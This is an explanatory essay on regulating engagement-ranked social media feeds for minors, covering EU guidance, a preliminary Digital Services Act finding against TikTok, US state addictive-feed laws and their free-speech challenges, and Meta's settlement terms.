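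The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors advise platforms to give more weight to what children say they want to see than to what their behaviour suggests. This is close to asking platforms to replace engagement with explicit feedback as the ranking goal, but the guidelines are non-binding advice on how to comply with the law.

In February 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design broke the Digital Services Act. The Commission cited infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender, and said that TikTok had not properly assessed the harm they could do. It suggested that TikTok might have to introduce effective screen breaks, phase out infinite scroll and adapt the recommender itself. TikTok rejected the findings. They are not final, but they challenge the recommender's design, which the American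 settlement doesn't. Fines under the Act can reach 6 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

### State laws and free speech

California and New York passed laws in 2024 that forbid platforms from giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. Both laws define such a feed mainly by whether it uses information about the user, with exceptions for things like posts from accounts the user has chosen to follow. The definitions don't depend on what the ranking maximises, so a feed personalised to predict which posts a teenager would later call worthwhile could count as addictive, while a list of the site's most provocative posts might not.

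Meta (2025) argues in a complaint that California's limits on personalised feeds violate the First Amendment. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a feed that applies the company's own content standards as protected speech, but it left open whether an algorithm that responds only to users' behaviour is also protected. If courts decide that it isn't, a platform that ranks by engagement alone would have less protection than one that ranks by quality or civility.

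A settlement can avoid this problem, as the example of like counts shows. In September 2025 a federal appeals court blocked the part of California's law that required platforms to hide like counts from minors by default, because it probably violated the First Amendment. Less than a year later, Meta agreed to hide them. Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, reports that some observers object to concessions like this, which courts might have struck down if a law had imposed them. A company can agree to limit its own speech, but users and rival companies weren't part of the bargain, and a state that wins such terms by threatening a huge penalty partly escapes constitutional review.

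### Would people use a different feed?

An optional feed helps only those who choose it. Cunningham and colleagues found that few people use ranking controls, although the choices of those who do are a good guide to quality. Fortune (2026) likewise says of Meta's settlement that a tool a teenager or parent has to find and turn on is very different from a limit built into the product.

Low use may mean that controls are hard to find or don't do much, rather than that people are happy with the default. The Mozilla Foundation tested YouTube's controls with more than 20,000 volunteers in 2022 and found that the "Not interested" button prevented only 11 per cent of unwanted recommendations. X, by contrast, shows its chronological feed in a tab at the top of the screen, and about a quarter of the people in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment were already using it. Meta's reminders might therefore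 make a difference, but parents who require the other feed will probably have a larger effect.

A chronological feed is biased towards whoever posts most. If someone follows ten friends who each post once a day and a news page that posts 30 times, the page supplies three quarters of the feed. Spammers can exploit this, and on Facebook the chronological feed contained more untrustworthy content than the usual one. Offering only a choice between engagement and date also leaves out the alternatives that researchers have tested, such as ranking by survey answers or by the user's own values. Neither the settlement nor the European rules require platforms to offer these.

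### The cost of acting alone

Meta argues that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another, so the restrictions will work only if TikTok and YouTube adopt them too. It gives no figures to support this, and it has an interest in slowing its rivals. Still, if many teenagers do switch, Meta loses their time and the teenagers gain little.

The settlement gives rivals little reason to join. A company that signs up must accept a one-hour limit and, by Meta's account, pay about $5.3 billion. By staying out, it avoids both under this deal and may gain the teenagers whom Meta's apps turn away. Meta would also save $5.3 billion if its rivals refused. The pressure to join has to come from the states, and Connecticut's attorney general has told TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat that they are next.

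Gioino contrasts Meta's deal with the 1998 American tobacco settlement, which protected the companies that signed by reducing their payments if they lost customers to competitors that hadn't signed. Meta's deal has no such protection. A law could bind every platform from the same day, but it would have to survive the constitutional challenge that Meta avoided by consenting.
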